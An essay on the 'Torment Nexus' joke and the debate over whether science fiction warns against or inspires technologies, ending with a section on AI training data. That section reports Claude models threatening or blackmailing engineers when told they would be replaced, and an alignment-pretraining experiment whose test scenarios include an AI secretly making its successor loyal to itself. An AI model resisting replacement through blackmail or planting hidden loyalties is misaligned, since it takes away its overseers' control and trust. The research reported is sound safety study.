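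The letter also makes a narrower claim about inevitability than Altman did in 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, while the signatories say only that no company can control the pace by itself. Their claim is easier to defend, but it gives labs less of an excuse. If governments could slow everyone down, a lab that lobbied against such a slowdown could no longer blame the race.

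### Whether the comparison flatters the companies

Other critics reject the story of an unstoppable superintelligence. In *AGI*, a 2025 episode of their podcast, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They called it science fiction and said that AGI is "not inevitable nor possibly even real". If AGI can't be built, the labs aren't building what the joke warns about.

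Bender and Hanna haven't criticized the Torment Nexus joke for making the labs sound more capable than they are, though one might expect them to. At the end of their *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), their guest Reo Eveleth joked that they deserved a medal for getting through the episode without mentioning the joke. Bender then told listeners to "steer clear of the Torment Nexus".

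In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow argues that people who call AI immoral in itself "elevate AI to the status of an extraordinary technology", which is what its sellers need investors to believe. He compares them to critics who accused Zuckerberg of controlling minds with big data, and so helped his sales staff convince advertisers. Doctorow considers AI an ordinary technology, mostly a good way to make plug-ins for other software.

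Doctorow doesn't mention the Torment Nexus, but his argument easily applies to it. The machine in Blechman's joke works, which implies that the company has excellent engineers despite its terrible judgement. A start-up looking for money might be happy with that description. Doctorow's objection is weaker against people who use the phrase loosely for surveillance or advertising, since they needn't believe the product is extraordinary.

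Marketing explains only part of why the labs talk about catastrophe. Years before OpenAI had a product to sell, Altman told Musk in a private email that AI was unstoppable, although he was also hoping for Musk's support. More recently, such talk has hurt the labs. After Anthropic revealed what its Claude Mythos model could do to widely used software, the Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

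The plug-in comparison also looks weaker now. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The evidence of danger also no longer comes only from companies selling AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in on its own, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

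## Whether science fiction warns against technologies or inspires them

The author in Blechman's joke writes a novel to prevent the Torment Nexus but gives a company the idea. In November 2023 the British novelist Charles Stross apologised for something similar. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reports that he gave a talk at a conference in Stuttgart and then published the text as "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". In a post with the same title, Werdmuller (2023) quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Whether he had anything to apologise for depends on how stories affect their readers, and writers disagree about that.

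### Bad readers and attractive machines

Stross mainly blamed readers. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, he wrote that rich men read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". That December he repeated the argument in Scientific American, where he told technology billionaires to stop trying to build the science fiction of their youth. His examples included Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos's preference for giant orbital habitats, Thiel's funding of AI and life extension, and the $10 billion that Zuckerberg had spent on the metaverse.

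The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction*, on Noahpinion, that it was hard to find a Torment Nexus on this list. Space colonies appear mostly in hopeful science fiction, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and novelists generally treat longer life as a good thing. Fiction about AI includes R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as the Terminator, and the people funding AI say they want the friendly kind.

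Smith also noticed that Stross was making two nearly opposite arguments. The first is that billionaires misread warnings. The second, which fills most of the article, is that billionaires understand the stories correctly when they learn from them that bold inventors should run the future. Stross traces American science fiction back to two magazine editors, Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, and says it inherited their enthusiasm for frontier colonialism and technological fixes, along with Campbell's racism. He adds that later writers recycled this material because audiences expected it.

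Both arguments could be right about different books, but only the first resembles the joke. Stross seems unsure how much of the genre is a warning. He told Nautilus that science fiction that obeys the laws of physics is more often a "horrible cautionary warning" than a desirable destination. On his blog, however, he said writers are entertainers and like the Torment Nexus because it makes "a cool setting for a noir detective story".

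In New Scientist in December 2025, the American writer Annalee Newitz distinguished two mistakes people make with science fiction. The first, the "Torment Nexus", is noticing a story's technology and ignoring its point, and Newitz gives Palantir and Zuckerberg's metaverse as examples. The second, the "Blueprint Problem", is believing that science fiction gives an exact model of what is coming, so that copying it will bring about a glorious future. A reader can make the second mistake even with a story that contains no warning. Newitz thinks people who want a better future have to imagine it for themselves.

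In both cases the fault lies with the reader. The novelist China Miéville took the same side in a 2025 TechCrunch interview, which Werdmuller (2025) recommends in *China Miéville says we shouldn't blame science fiction for its bad readers*. For Miéville, science fiction is about its author's own time, so anyone who treats it as a plan has misunderstood it.

The Sri Lankan novelist Vajra Chandrasekera is less forgiving of writers. In a 2024 interview with the Ancillary Review of Books, Chandrasekera claimed to love the joke but said that it "elides culpability". Writers can protest that they were only warning people, Chandrasekera argued, when in fact they "kind of did, a little bit, mean to make it sound cool". Stross practically admits this in his remark about detective stories. A novelist has to keep readers interested in an invented world for several hundred pages, and the easiest way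 is to make that world exciting. In *Snow Crash*, for example, the hero lives in a storage unit but is a celebrated swordsman in the metaverse.

Even an unattractive portrayal can draw people to what it warns against. Smith's example is *Liar's Poker*, Michael Lewis's memoir about the excesses of bond traders in the 1980s. Lewis meant it as a cautionary tale, but many fans asked him how to get into bond trading. The problem is therefore not limited to science fiction.

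Jo Lindsay Walton of the University of Sussex suggests that science fiction may unavoidably inspire the technologies it warns against. In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature*, Walton writes that perhaps science fiction "can stimulate innovation, but cannot suppress it", just as people told not to think of a pink elephant immediately think of one. This seems suspiciously one-sided. One of Smith's readers objected to a similar view held by the scholar Tyler Austin Harper, arguing that anyone who believes fiction inspires bad inventions should also take seriously the idea that it inspires good behaviour.

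Still, science fiction may inspire technologies more easily than it prevents them, because a few enthusiasts with money can build a machine, while a novelist who wants to prevent it has to persuade almost everyone who could build it. The same novel might put off a thousand engineers and still fail because it inspired ten. But "cannot suppress" is probably too strong, because a successful warning leaves very little trace. If an engineer reads a novel and decides to work on something else, there is usually no public record of that decision.

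### How engineers use science fiction

Smith calls the influence of literature a very difficult empirical question. A researcher might compare regions before and after a government censored certain books, but governments censor books partly because of what people already believe. Readers also choose their own books. Smith suspects that billionaires who learn from science fiction that billionaires are good already wanted to hear that when they started reading.

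A more modest approach is to ask people who build things. Between August 2023 and August 2024, Mason-Wilkes interviewed 22 people connected with Britain's drone and flying-taxi industry, for an average of 55 minutes each, and visited five sites for *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation*. He chose interviewees for variety, from engineers to publicity staff, and does not claim that they represent the industry.

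Some treated science fiction as a source of technical challenges. Scott, an engineer, said that such films always made him think, "Why can't we do this?" He mentioned *Stealth*, in which an AI fighter plane that is supposed to support human pilots goes rogue. He thought the film was awful but its concept was a sound way to reduce the risk to pilots. Mason-Wilkes pairs this with a note from a site visit, where he saw a scale model of a drone meant to be an AI wingman for military aircraft. He cites Blechman's tweet as a parody of this attitude, and it fits Scott well, since he remembered the plane but disregarded the fact that it went rogue.

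But the study doesn't show that *Stealth* gave anyone the idea for the drone. Air forces have their own reasons for wanting one, and an engineer may mention a film just to help a visitor understand. A manager called Hank explained his firm's facial recognition sensors for soldiers by comparing them with the equipment in *Aliens*, which transmits what marines see and their vital signs to a command post, and mostly lets their commander watch them die. "This is like that," Hank said, but he could easily have thought of the comparison after the firm had designed the sensors.

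In the clearest case of fiction influencing a product, an executive, Victor, deliberately based his prototype's look on the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He was worried about news of "death drones" in Ukraine and wanted people to associate his aircraft with their childhoods. Other executives used films to explain flying taxis to outsiders. But one, Tony, thought the industry should stop talking about *The Jetsons* because flying cars have come to stand for a future that never arrives.

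One manager, Mo, had taken *Blade Runner* as a warning. Mo did not want "a future looking like Blade Runner", where aircraft fly between dark tower blocks with no greenery, and so chose to make aircraft that were less intrusive and more ordinary. The film isn't really a warning against flying cars, so Mo had no obligation to give them up. Still, the founders of the AI labs responded similarly when they heard a warning about a technology and decided to build a safer version of it.

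Mason-Wilkes concludes that fiction prompts these innovators to ask how to build something far more often than whether anyone should want it. His interviews are good evidence that such habits exist, but they don't show what the same people would have built without the films. They also can't test Walton's claim that fiction never suppresses invention, because anyone *Blade Runner* put off flying taxis would not have been working in the industry.

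### The Culture novels

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are a harder case for both sides, because the executives who admire them aren't ignoring a warning. Banks, a Scottish socialist, imagined the Culture as a spacefaring society without money or scarcity. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run it, mostly with great kindness, while the human citizens play games, take drugs and change sex when they feel like it.

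Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026) lists technology executives who admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. Hassabis described the series as "the best picture of a post-AGI future". In his 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei used *The Player of Games* to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

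Boucher and McAvan think the executives' reading of Banks, a socialist who hated the super-rich, is too simple, but they acknowledge that he clearly preferred the Culture to the alternatives. On AI, then, his admirers have understood him quite well. They are less attentive to the fact that nobody in the Culture owns the Minds or pays to use them.

Boucher and McAvan also blame the novels. Banks included characters who object to the Culture, such as Horza in *Consider Phlebas*, who sides with a religious empire because he would rather trust fallible living creatures than be ruled by machines. These characters lose, which leaves government by benevolent AI as the only decent option. The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which manipulates and sabotages less enlightened societies for their own good. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance could use this to excuse the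 harm AI does along the way.

That is a plausible account of how the novels could be useful to an executive, but there is much less evidence that any executive uses them this way. Musk named his family office Excession, after an immensely advanced object in one of the books. Boucher and McAvan infer that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond current morality, but the name of an office is weak evidence for that. They are more careful elsewhere, denying that Silicon Valley's leaders are trying to turn the novels into fact and saying that Banks gives these leaders a ready-made vision to justify what they already want.

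If so, Smith's suspicion about readers looks right, since the billionaires took up the machines that run Banks's left-wing utopia but not its politics. Stross's theory that they absorbed the right-wing values of old American magazines does not explain why they chose Banks. Chandrasekera's complaint fits better, because few writers have made superintelligence look as appealing as Banks did.

### Why a warning in a story is not evidence

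The Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way. Hassabis can enjoy the Culture as a picture of life after AGI, but it gives him no reason to expect real superintelligent machines to be kind. Stories about murderous machines likewise give no reason to expect real ones to be murderous.

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objected to people who begin a discussion of AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if these films were records of real events. Scriptwriters choose events for dramatic effect, and vivid details make an outcome feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. Even people who reject a film's prediction tend to start from it and adjust, when they should start from what they know about AI.

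Writers have a strong reason to make technology go wrong in their stories. The Adam Smith Institute's *Well, yes, those Sci-Fi dystopias*, a reply to Stross, argues that "And then everything was lovely" is not much of a storyline. The large number of films about murderous AI is therefore mainly evidence of what audiences enjoy.

A novelist's warning about a real technology does not show that the technology is dangerous. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Blechman's joke as an argument, because they must also show that the novelist's reasons hold outside the book. Yudkowsky does not rest his case against AI on stories.

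A story can still prompt someone to investigate a question. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The evidence that those computers were vulnerable came from the general's inquiry, but Reagan might not have asked for it without the film. The episode also counts at least a little against Walton's pessimism, because the film led the government to take a precaution, although it led nobody to give up computers.

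### Stories in AI training data

Smith thought the influence of fiction was hard to test because nobody can control everything a person reads. But researchers can control the text they use to train a language model, which led in 2026 to a more literal version of the question: whether AI models learn to behave badly from texts about bad AI. This version has nothing to do with Blechman's joke.

Anthropic believes that science fiction probably contributed to bad behaviour in its own models. In tests before Claude Opus 4 was released in 2025, the model sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced (Euronews, 2026). Some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, according to Dataconomy, but models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have not done so in testing. On 8 May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the original source of the behaviour was probably internet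 text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and admitted that its own later training at the time had not improved matters. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that a technical post named science fiction stories in particular and suggested further training on synthetic stories about AI that acts ethically.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea with a controlled experiment. They trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most writing about AI filtered out, from stories about evil robots to safety researchers' papers. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. The third model's documents described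 AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's described them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

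| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model only slightly preferred the better one. Removing the writing about AI helped, which suggests that what people say about AI online makes models somewhat worse. The extra documents about bad AI had a small effect on the first set and none on the second. After the researchers gave all four models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the one with the bad examples did better than the ordinary model. The benefit of the good examples was much larger, and it lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest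 and harmless, the model given the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one.

None of this shows that novels and films are to blame. The filter removed journalism and research as well as fiction, and the synthetic documents mixed science fiction passages with news articles and lecture transcripts. Tice and colleagues also tried stories about good AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the documents written for the test situations. The researchers suggest this is because stories are mostly plot and scenery, while the other documents resembled the test more closely. This result is a reason to doubt Anthropic's emphasis on science fiction, and perhaps its remedy, although much larger models may learn more from a story.

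The experiment also measured which answer a model picked in a short quiz, and models this small can't carry out a long deception. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points. But many of their documents about well-behaved AI do include the danger: they describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explain why it chooses the other one.
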